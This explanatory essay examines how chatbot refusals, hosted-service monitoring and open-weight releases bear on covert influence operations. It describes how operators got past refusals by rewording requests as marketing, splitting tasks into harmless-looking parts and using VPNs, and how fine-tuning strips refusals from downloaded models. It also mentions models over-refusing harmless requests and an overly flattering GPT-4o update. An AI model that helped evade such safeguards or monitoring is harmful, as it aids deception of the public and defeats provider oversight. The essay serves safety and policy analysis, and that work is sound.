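# Jailbroken chatbots, open-weight models and influence operations

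## How chatbots are trained to refuse, and what influence operations want from them

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer most requests but decline others, including some requests for propaganda. A user who asks for a plan to smear a politician through fake accounts, for example, will usually get a refusal. Users can often get round that refusal with a jailbreak, an input that leads a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Some companies also publish models that anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter to remove the refusals. Researchers and companies disagree about how much this matters for influence operations, the deceptive campaigns in which states and hired firms try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. They disagree partly about how refusals work and partly about what the people who run such campaigns need from a language model.

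### From predicting text to refusing

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two of the model's simple processing units. During pre-training, the developers' software runs through billions or trillions of examples and automatically adjusts the weights when the model predicts wrongly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, including how slogans, editorials and angry comments read, but it only continues text. If given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions in the same style,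 because many web pages contain lists like that.

Predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from following an instruction helpfully and safely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 towards the second goal with a method that developers still build on. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples (here, about 13,000 prompts). The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train a separate reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they had the chatbot answer another set of about 31,000 prompts and adjusted its weights to favour answers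 that the reward model scored highly, a step called reinforcement learning. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Refusal training uses the same machinery with different examples. Developers mix in harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and train the model to imitate those answers along with all the others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that this training makes as small as possible, averaged over all the examples:

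$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the request, y<sub>t</sub> is the word at position t in the example answer, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that word, after the request and the answer so far. Making the sum smaller means making each word of the example answer more likely. The formula has no term for harm, so a model learns to write "I can't help with that" the same way it learns any other answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work which found that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

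AI models now share the grading with human raters. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with AI graders that follow a written content policy. One grader scores an answer's safety (s) and another its helpfulness (h), both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product, r = h × s. A fully helpful but plainly unsafe answer gets no reward. A curt refusal gets little because it is safe but unhelpful, and a safe partial answer with useful alternatives gets more than either. OpenAI made the change because flat refusals depend heavily on how a user words the request. Its earlier model o3 answered one technical question in full but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious terms. In controlled experiments, the new training made answers safer than refusal training did when the user's intent was unclear,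 and about equally safe when it was openly malicious. The test prompts covered topics such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data. Political propaganda is not on that list, so the gains may not carry over to it.

A refusal is therefore a learned tendency. A model has no line of code that checks for a forbidden topic and prints a fixed message, as ordinary software could, so its developers can only make refusal more or less probable for different kinds of request. In an experiment reported in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), researchers fine-tuned six models on refusals alone, about 700 examples at a time, in five categories of harm. The models then refused 93 to 100% of harmful requests, but also 18.6 to 99.2% of harmless ones, because the examples hadn't taught them which requests to accept.

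The tendency to refuse also takes different forms inside different models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three small open models and found that the method changed how the model computes a refusal. No method combined refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. The models had only eight or nine billion weights, and large commercial ones may differ. Still, they warn against treating current training as a reliable defence where security matters.

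### Three places for a safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that limits what a model will produce or who may use it. Refusal training builds a safeguard into the model's weights, while other safeguards are outside the model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, but ChatGPT, as Bengio and colleagues explain, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. That software can include filters, often smaller models called classifiers, which check what the user typed or what the model wrote and block it if it looks harmful, even when the model itself would not have refused.

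The third place is the account. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are hosted chatbots, which means the model runs on the provider's servers. The provider can therefore decide who gets in, review a user's requests over weeks, and close the account. OpenAI, for instance, does not allow access from Russia or China, although the operators it has caught there got in through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Reviewing an account gives the provider evidence that refusal training cannot use, because a request that seems unremarkable by itself may be suspicious when the same user has sent hundreds like it.

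In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update to the previous edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) sort safeguards by when they apply: during training, at deployment, or afterwards through monitoring. They recommend combining them, since each has flaws and a request that gets past one may be stopped by the next. Sorting safeguards by where they operate gives nearly the same list, but it also shows what happens when the model leaves the provider's servers.

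### What people get when they download the weights

An open-weight model is one whose developer has put its weights, which are files of numbers, online for anyone to download. With suitable hardware and freely available software, users can run the model offline, without sending any requests to the developer. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. Users can change them by fine-tuning the model or editing the weights directly. OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released open-weight models, so the same firm may run a hosted chatbot and give away the weights of another model.

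Of the three places for a safeguard, only the weights are included in the download. The provider's filters and account controls stay on its servers. The new owner may add filters, but someone who wants propaganda has no reason to. Any refusal training is stored in the weights, which the user now controls, and as Bengio and colleagues note, releasing weights is irreversible.

Calling such models "open source", as many people do, claims too much. In software, the term promises the source code in the form a programmer would want for making changes. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the organisation behind the standard definition, the Open Source Initiative, addresses the lack of a clear equivalent for AI systems, which consist of data and weights as well as code. It says users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, which the Open Source Initiative argues requires the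 training code and either the training data or a full account of the data. Most downloadable models come with neither, so outsiders cannot reproduce the training or check where a bias came from. That is a serious problem for auditors, but it hardly affects propagandists, who need only the weights to run the model and perhaps fine-tune it.

### The work of an influence operation

Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, defines influence operations as efforts to influence public debate or political decisions that rely at least partly on covert activity. He distinguishes them from disinformation, the deliberate spreading of false information, so an influence operation can use true information. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans and complained about electricity prices while linking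 to genuine news stories. This was an influence operation because the people posting hid their identity, and a model has no access to that information when it receives a request for a short comment on electricity prices.

Writing posts is only part of running an influence operation. Someone also has to plan the campaign, invent personas, supply them with articles and comments in the right language, add pictures, post it all from accounts that look real, and report the results to a superior. OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned, including *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), contain an example of each task.

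| Task | What a banned user wanted from ChatGPT | How the request looks on its face | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | Harmful, and the model refused | OpenAI, February |
| Personas | Messages in the voices of invented Chinese immigrants in the US | Harmless as fiction, harmful if the user mentions the deception | OpenAI, June |
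| Articles | Long commentaries on African politics, many of which ran under the name of a scholar who seems not to exist | Ordinary writing | OpenAI, February |
| Comments | Short posts in batches, in one case seven from a single prompt | Ordinary, unless they attack a named person | OpenAI, February |
| Translation | Articles on a criminal case, from Russian into Argentinian Spanish | Office work | OpenAI, February |
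| Images | Logos for a dozen Telegram channels | Office work | OpenAI, August |
| Distribution | Code to automate logins on several social media platforms | Ordinary programming, somewhat suspicious | OpenAI, June |
| Reports to superiors | Edits to status reports on covert campaigns | Office work in form, revealing in content | OpenAI, February |

Of these tasks, only planning almost always reveals an influence operation, because a plan has to state its purpose. Requests for comments sometimes do too. ChatGPT refused, for example, to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident whom the operators in the June report wanted to harass. Most of the other requests could come from any marketing department. The same operators had ChatGPT extract usernames from text, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets, and a rule that blocked these requests would probably block a lot of ordinary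 office work too. In 2025, Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney found that a commercial model refused their direct request for disinformation about Australian political parties but complied once they presented it as routine marketing.

The status reports are unusual because a careful reader would have known what they were, even though the request was only to polish the prose. Their text described covert work against dissidents and foreign politicians.

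OpenAI's cases are a biased sample. They cover people who chose ChatGPT and got caught, so they provide little evidence about operators who use other models or none. Even the operators in these cases do many tasks without ChatGPT. The Russian campaign in the August report used it mainly for social media posts promoting the website of a supposed think tank. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from that website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

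### The Breakout Scale

Producing all this material is no guarantee that anyone reads it, and investigators needed a way to compare operations by how far they get. Counting views does not work well. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran thousands of fake accounts, but the figure left out other platforms and revealed nothing about what the posts did to anyone. Changes in opinion would be the better measure, but outsiders can hardly observe them while a campaign is running. Nimmo chose something that they can observe. He looks for the insertion point, the place where the operators first plant a message, and then for breakout moments, when people outside the operation carry it into a new community. His scale has six categories:

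1. The operation stays on one platform and within the community where it began. In 2017 a Polish campaign on Twitter produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and was back to zero within a couple of hours.
2. It reaches new communities on a single platform, or it runs on several platforms and breaks out on none. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but when Nimmo wrote, the reactions to its posts came from the network itself.
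3. It breaks out into several communities on several platforms. The QAnon conspiracy theory was here before the mainstream press reported on it. Operations seldom stay at this level for long, because a story that spreads so widely tends to attract journalists.
4. Mainstream media pick it up. In January 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embedded tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts in an article, as if they were the voices of ordinary Americans.
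5. A celebrity or leading politician repeats the message. The musician Roger Waters did this with the false claim that the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, were fake.
6. It brings about a policy response or some other concrete action, or it calls for violence. Russian military intelligence hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016, and the leaks that followed led its chairwoman to resign.

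A rating describes an operation at one moment. The Internet Research Agency had little breakout in 2014, was in Category Six in late 2016, and by October 2019 was down to one platform with limited spread.

The scale measures potential impact, so an operation can rank high even if it achieves little. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns, which puts the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt.

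The categories also do not rank operations by audience size. OpenAI placed a campaign defending an alleged cult leader at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina had run some of its articles, although its typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions. A Russian content farm had a post with over 150,000 views on X, but OpenAI placed it only in Category Three because no mainstream outlet had picked up the material.

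The Breakout Scale fits campaigns that try to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, argues that it misses operators who try to win trust inside a community or influence people one conversation at a time. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raised the same problem in 2025 after finding a firm that used Claude to run fake political personas for paying clients. Such a persona may influence a few hundred people who have come to know it, but the scale would still rank it near the bottom.

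## The view that safeguards on hosted chatbots are worth having

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ investigators who look for influence operations among their own users. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale, is the first-named author of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). These teams argue that safeguards are useful even when a model fails to refuse, because the provider can still match its output to posts on social media, ban the user and warn other companies.

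### How an imperfect safeguard helps

A refusal slows an operator down even when a workaround exists, because the operator has to find a wording that works or split the job into harmless-looking parts and assemble them elsewhere. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who, after ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious programs, had to ask for separate pieces of code that also have legitimate uses. Refusals probably delay propagandists less, since a translated article or a short comment can be posted as it stands. The delay can also be short. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi in mid-October 2025, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it before the end of the month.

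Monitoring is the second safeguard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models, sets out several ways to argue that malicious users cannot do great harm with a model. One is that the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. Another is that people and software monitoring its use will catch anyone it does help before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. OpenAI wrote this with weapons and hacking in mind, but the monitoring argument may suit influence operations better, because a propaganda campaign needs a steady supply of material for months, while a few answers could be enough to help someone build a weapon.

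If monitoring software has only a 1% chance of noticing something wrong in any one request, and the chances are independent, the probability that an account gets through n requests unnoticed is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is 37% after 100 requests and 5% after 300. Real requests are not independent, and if 300 translations all look like office work, the last is no more suspicious than the first. Still, an operator who does everything in one account gives investigators many chances to find a revealing request.

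### Bans, blocked countries and warnings

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its policies, including networks used for scams and hacking as well as influence operations. It also shares technical clues with other companies, which matters because an operator banned from one chatbot can open an account with another. The firm that Anthropic caught running political personas for paying clients is an example. OpenAI used Anthropic's published account to connect the case to an operator it had banned the year before.

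Bans do not always last. OpenAI acted against a Russian operation called Stop News in 2024, but by 2025 its operators were back on ChatGPT, writing scripts for news-style videos. A ban also does not remove an operation's social media accounts. After OpenAI banned the people behind a Chinese operation aimed partly at the Philippines, the news site Philstar found that some of the operation's accounts on X were still posting. Country restrictions are weaker still, since a virtual private network (VPN) can get past them. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes Iranian operators who used VPNs, as the Russian and Chinese operators did.

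Some evidence indicates that exposure changes what operators do. When Stop News returned, it made far fewer images with ChatGPT than before. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, observed that the operation's use of AI-generated images had fallen sharply since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The timing suggests that publicity had an effect, but the operators may have had other reasons, and they replaced the images with text and video.

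### What routine work gives away

The investigators' most distinctive argument is that hosted chatbots let providers see what influence operators are doing. An operator who asks a chatbot to tidy up a memo shows the provider a document meant only for colleagues. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America. Its members mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Fake material made with AI was a small part of their work. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that these underlings wanted a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that taking it helped get them caught.

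OpenAI's February 2026 investigation of a user linked to Chinese law enforcement shows how this works. Investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the user's status reports and found memes attacking Takaichi on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. One of the X accounts had insulted the dissident Li Ying ten months earlier. Another prompt described a website as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", the exact words in the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied to the Spamouflage network in 2024. A third described spreading fake obituaries of the dissident Jie Lijian, which matched a Voice of America report from 2023.

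None of the online material OpenAI found in this case appeared to come from its models, so a search for ChatGPT's output would have missed it. But one person's editing requests led investigators to a programme that apparently had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Work reports can also help social media companies. In a case OpenAI published in June 2026, the reports described how the operators expected Facebook to detect them and how they planned to keep their accounts active.

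However, reports to superiors are unreliable evidence because their writers want to look successful. NPR notes that the Russians in Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Investigators can check a hashtag or a website, but many of the tactics in the Chinese reports, such as threatening private messages, leave no public trace.

Exposure can also come late. Antoniuk reports that an Iranian operation published nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists between July 2025 and October 2026. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. Linvill thinks AI made their prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. If they used ChatGPT for most of those 15 months, they got real help from it before OpenAI stopped them.

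Refusals can also reduce visibility, since an operator who meets too many may move to a service that nobody monitors. The user who wanted to discredit Takaichi stayed, and about two weeks after the refusal brought ChatGPT a status report on the campaign. But that was one careless user, and others can learn from published cases. A scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes after months of online discussion about them as a sign of AI writing.

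### The gray zone

OpenAI places requests that an ordinary office worker might also make in a "gray zone", where only the context shows whether they are innocent or abusive. Better refusal training would not solve this problem, because the model receives only the text of the request.

Investigators can look at users' behavior as well as their words. In the June 2026 cases, the operators wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, asked for batches of short comments in English and hid their location, and the comments then appeared on X under the names of supposed Americans. These facts together are much harder to explain innocently than any one of them alone, since plenty of people write in one language and post in another, and many use virtual private networks for privacy.

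A clearer example comes from the Chinese operation aimed at the Philippines, which also targeted Hong Kong. One of its operators posted an attack on pro-democracy figures there, then had ChatGPT write a reply praising them. The two posts appeared on X from different accounts. Each expresses an ordinary political opinion, so only someone who knows that both came from the same operator can see the deception.

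OpenAI says it judges patterns of behaviour rather than single prompts so that it can stop abuse without disrupting other users' work. The risk of disrupting innocent users is considerable because influence operations are rare among a chatbot's users. Anthropic found that all election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of the use of its products in 2024, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US election, and most of that was presumably innocent. The earlier arithmetic also applies to innocent users. If software wrongly flagged one request in a thousand, a user with 300 harmless requests would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. A provider that banned every flagged account would lose many honest customers, so the software can do little more than help investigators decide where to look.

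### Weapons filters and the removal of persuasion

Critics of this view can point out that the companies' strongest safeguards are for dangers other than influence operations. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* largely supports this. Under it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, OpenAI may not release it without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A similar rule covers hacking, but none covers propaganda.

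A filter like those used for weapons would probably do little against influence operations. A classifier can learn to recognise instructions for making a nerve agent because they are dangerous whoever asks for them, whereas the harm in a comment about electricity prices depends on who is asking. The lower priority given to influence operations may matter more for how many investigators a company employs and how quickly they find an operation.

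The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and graded each on a scale from low to critical. The April 2025 revision moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research and removed persuasion altogether. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

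OpenAI's stated reason is that persuasion does not meet the framework's criteria. A tracked risk must have a plausible path to severe harm, be measurable, be severe, be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It added that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards that show where content came from.

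The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He accepted the logic of leaving out harms that people can deal with once they appear, but objected that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it started. The severity threshold seems at least as likely an explanation, and OpenAI refers to it directly. A covert campaign that tipped a close election would do serious and perhaps irreversible damage without killing thousands of people. OpenAI could therefore be right that persuasion does not meet its test, but the test is still a poor guide to political harm.

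Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In practice, OpenAI no longer commits to testing models for persuasion before release. It commits to testing each frontier model for tracked risks and holding it back if the safeguards are inadequate, but for persuasion it promised only to keep studying the subject. Account investigations never depended on that process, and OpenAI has continued to publish them, but the framework's thresholds do not require it to put any particular effort into them.

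### The rules on political content in late 2026

OpenAI now limits political persuasion mainly through its usage policies, which do not forbid it altogether. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page from 2026, prohibits producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rule applies to every user, including people who do not work for a campaign.

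| A user may ask for | A user may not ask for |
|---|---|
| Help with a speech that a person will deliver | Campaign emails, texts, posts or comments at scale |
| Ideas for slogans | Versions of a message for different groups of voters, even if a person checks each one |
| Analysis of polls for internal planning | A decision on which voter should get which message |
| Internal memos and administrative work | A public chatbot that talks to voters for a campaign |

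OpenAI also bans fake endorsements, fake letters from voters and other astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public support. It says the limits on campaigning are partly meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

These rules fit the gray zone because they mostly concern the scale of the work and who is hiding behind it. They also leave enforcement to the people who can see a whole account. Many influence operations support no candidate or ballot measure, so the relevant rules for them are those against deception. OpenAI said in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the US midterm elections, that it acts against people who use its tools to mislead others about the origin of AI-generated content, including in coordinated campaigns. It restricts their access or closes their accounts.

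Anthropic has relaxed its rules on open campaigning. In 2024 it prohibited users from promoting candidates or parties. By April 2026, it was testing Claude on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, which included creating campaign content. It separately tested how well Claude resists influence operations that use fake personas or fabricated content.

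## The view that downloadable models make those safeguards optional

Account reviews, bans and warnings between companies only work on people who use a model through somebody else's server, so anyone who downloads a model can avoid them. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, concludes that defenders should rely less on controlling who can use a model and more on finding campaigns already running. Researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) in Riga, at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, and at Waterloo in Canada share the premise but differ on the remedy. If they are right, the most important decision is whether to publish a model's weights, and a developer cannot undo publication.

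### GPT-2 and the attempt to hold weights back

OpenAI faced that decision in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It feared that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released the next two versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of this staged release, describes it as a way to gain time to study risks before each larger version came out.

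Outside researchers used those months to test the model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell University study, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI cited that small difference as a reason to release the full model, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

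OpenAI's restraint was already losing its effect. By August, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that one independent researcher announced on Twitter that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The staged release delayed the full model by nine months and allowed some useful research, but it could not have achieved much more because other groups could publish equivalent models.

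### What a developer gives up on release

In 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged in the accompanying documentation that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe the losses in more detail:

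- Filters and bans lose their force, because both depended on the provider's servers.
- The developer has no logs, because requests never reach its servers. The status reports that led OpenAI to a large Chinese programme would have stayed on the operators' own machines.
- Patches reach only those who install them, whereas a hosted provider can correct a fault for all its users at once.
- Recall is impossible. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It has no such option with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

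Refusal training is included in the downloaded weights, but Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, could largely undo it in all 21 open-weight models they tested. The models kept most of their general ability. Operators do not need to do this themselves, since Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that others have already altered and shared.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, which announced the *TamperBench* results, lists mass disinformation campaigns among the dangers. The word "leading" is somewhat overstated, since the 21 models had at most about eight billion weights each, though the team also ran tests on models with 32 and 70 billion. Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor on the team, defends open release and calls such models "essential to AI research and accountability", but she and her colleagues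 want stronger protections in the weights.

### The argument from substitution

This view rests on the fact that an influence operator needs only one model. A refusal from Claude matters only if every other adequate model refuses too. Once the weights of one adequate model are public, the operator has a model that can be made to comply, with no provider to log requests or close accounts. The weakest adequate model therefore sets the barrier for everyone, and a better safeguard on a stronger model does not raise it.

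Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put numbers on this. In Musser's model, staff have a language model draft short posts and then approve the usable ones. Suppose that producing and checking one draft costs c, and that a share p of the drafts are usable. Each usable post then costs c/p. Monitoring makes a hosted model dearer, because the operator keeps losing accounts and has to open new ones, but the operator will put up with this only until the extra cost per post reaches

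$$\frac{c}{p_{\text{open}}} - \frac{c}{p_{\text{hosted}}}$$

Once monitoring makes a hosted model more expensive to use than an open-weight one, the operator switches, and better monitoring adds nothing further to the operator's costs. Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour from reports on Russian propaganda firms. Combined with the other assumptions, these put the cost of having a person review one draft at about 10 cents. If 80% of a hosted model's drafts are usable and 72% of an open-weight model's are, monitoring can add at most about 1.4 cents per post, or $140,000 over a campaign of ten million posts.

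Musser's simulations varied all the assumptions at once. With no open-weight alternative, perfect monitoring could add as much as $3.5 million to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign. With an alternative that was 90% as reliable, and both models giving usable drafts more than half the time, that maximum fell below $250,000. Writing all the posts by hand would cost about $4.4 million at Musser's average of 44 cents each, so an extra $250,000 would barely reduce the savings from using AI. If the open-weight model is just as good, monitoring adds nothing to the cost.

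The calculation counts getting caught only as the loss of between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. It omits the risk of exposure, although the operators in OpenAI's reports lost their secrecy as well as their accounts. An operator who fully considered that risk would switch to a downloadable model sooner, which helps the substitution argument. But the main benefit that OpenAI's investigators claim comes from operators who overlook the risk, and a model that assumes propagandists minimise their costs excludes those operators.

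### Small models on ordinary hardware

Musser had to assume that open-weight models would be good enough. Olejnik, of King's College London, tested this with four small models that run on consumer hardware, one of which is built into Google's Chrome browser. He wrote eight short persona descriptions, such as a far-right voice with an aggressive, sarcastic style, and took 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the reply that best challenges it. Each model answered every original post and every winning reply in the voice of each persona, for a total of 11,520 replies.

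Another copy of one of the four models filled a fifth role, that of judge. It scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it matched its persona's style, tone and politics, and the typical score was a little above 4. The persona made more difference than the model. Arguing back also made the personas more partisan. Depending on the model, 42 to 64% of far-left and far-right replies to an original post counted as extreme, compared with 69 to 85% of replies to a counter-argument.

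Olejnik ran the models without first removing their safeguards, and none of the replies was a refusal. An operator can therefore produce partisan comments at home without modifying the weights. But many hosted chatbots would probably also write a sarcastic right-wing reply to a Reddit post, which suggests that refusal training had little effect on the outcome and that the operator's gain from running a model locally is privacy.

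Olejnik used no human raters and did not test whether the replies would persuade anyone or pass as human. An AI judge may be too lenient, although this one did not favour replies from its own model, which got the lowest average scores for staying in character. The study covers only short English replies on a single forum. Olejnik's conclusion that small actors can now automate propaganda production is reasonable for comments of about 300 characters, but he did not test longer articles or months of conversation. He also sees an opportunity for defenders, because a persona that never changes across topics may be easier to detect.

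### StratCom's test of eight models

The StratCom study *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) examines misuse more directly, by running batches of adversarial prompts, from plain requests to jailbreaks, against eight models. A model's vulnerability score is the percentage of prompts that got it to produce something against policy.

| Model | Access | Misinformation | Other harmful content |
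|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Hosted | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Hosted | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Hosted | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral Medium | Hosted | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open-weight | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hosted | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| A model with its refusals removed | Open-weight | 80% | 74.5% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia stress the last row, and on weapons, drugs and similar topics the altered model does score far above the rest. On misinformation, it scores less than six points above DeepSeek-R1 with its safeguards in place, and less than nine above Gemini 2.5 Pro, a hosted chatbot. The figures fit the claim that the weakest model sets the barrier better than the claim that open release lowers it, because in this test an operator could have done nearly as well on Google's servers, though Google might have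 noticed.

The study gives few details of its method. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia do not say how many prompts they used, so readers cannot tell whether a gap of six points is meaningful, and they do not report how the altered model scored before it was altered. Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security services, contributed to the work. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also describe a seven-day health disinformation campaign by an automated system that supposedly reached more than 85,000 people and raised searches for "natural heart supplements" by 35%. They do not explain who ran it, how they measured its effects or whether it took place on real platforms, so it is poor evidence of what such systems can do.

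Unusually for this debate, they recommend that Western governments prepare defences and also use altered open-weight models for their own influence operations, under suitable oversight. They evidently consider the technique practical.

### Skill, money and quality

Defenders of hosted safeguards can reply that running one's own model takes skill and money and produces worse text. The objection about quality has weakened most. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models,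 but influence operators cannot use those.

Other measures give a somewhat larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and put open models 4 to 6 months behind where the test questions were public, but 8 to 10 months where they were secret, so public scores may overstate their ability. Even a ten-month gap is not much of an obstacle to someone who wants short political comments, because these indexes test difficult reasoning and programming, and Olejnik's small models could already keep to a political position in 2025.

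However, the two halves of this case rest on different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to what Moonshot calls the "3T class" (Maier, 2026), meaning roughly three trillion weights. That is about a hundred times as many as the largest model Olejnik is known to have run, and far too many for a home computer. A state agency could buy the servers needed to run it, but a small firm would more likely rent them.

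Renting access to a model is cheap. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for Kimi's output. At Musser's estimate of 40 tokens per post, the text of ten million posts would cost $4,000, plus whatever the operator pays for prompts and for the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Staff wages would cost far more. But using Moonshot's own service puts a company back between the operator and the model. To avoid that, the operator has to install the weights on rented machines, which takes more skill, or settle for a smaller model.

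For small campaigns, fine-tuning an open-weight model may not be worth the trouble. Musser considered an operator who spends $600 on fine-tuning such a model until it matches a lightly monitored hosted one, and estimated that this pays off only after about 130,000 posts, with a plausible range from 38,000 to 420,000. The Iranian operation that published nearly 100 articles in 15 months fell far short of that. The estimate dates from 2023, though, and an operator today could often skip the fine-tuning because downloadable models are now much better.

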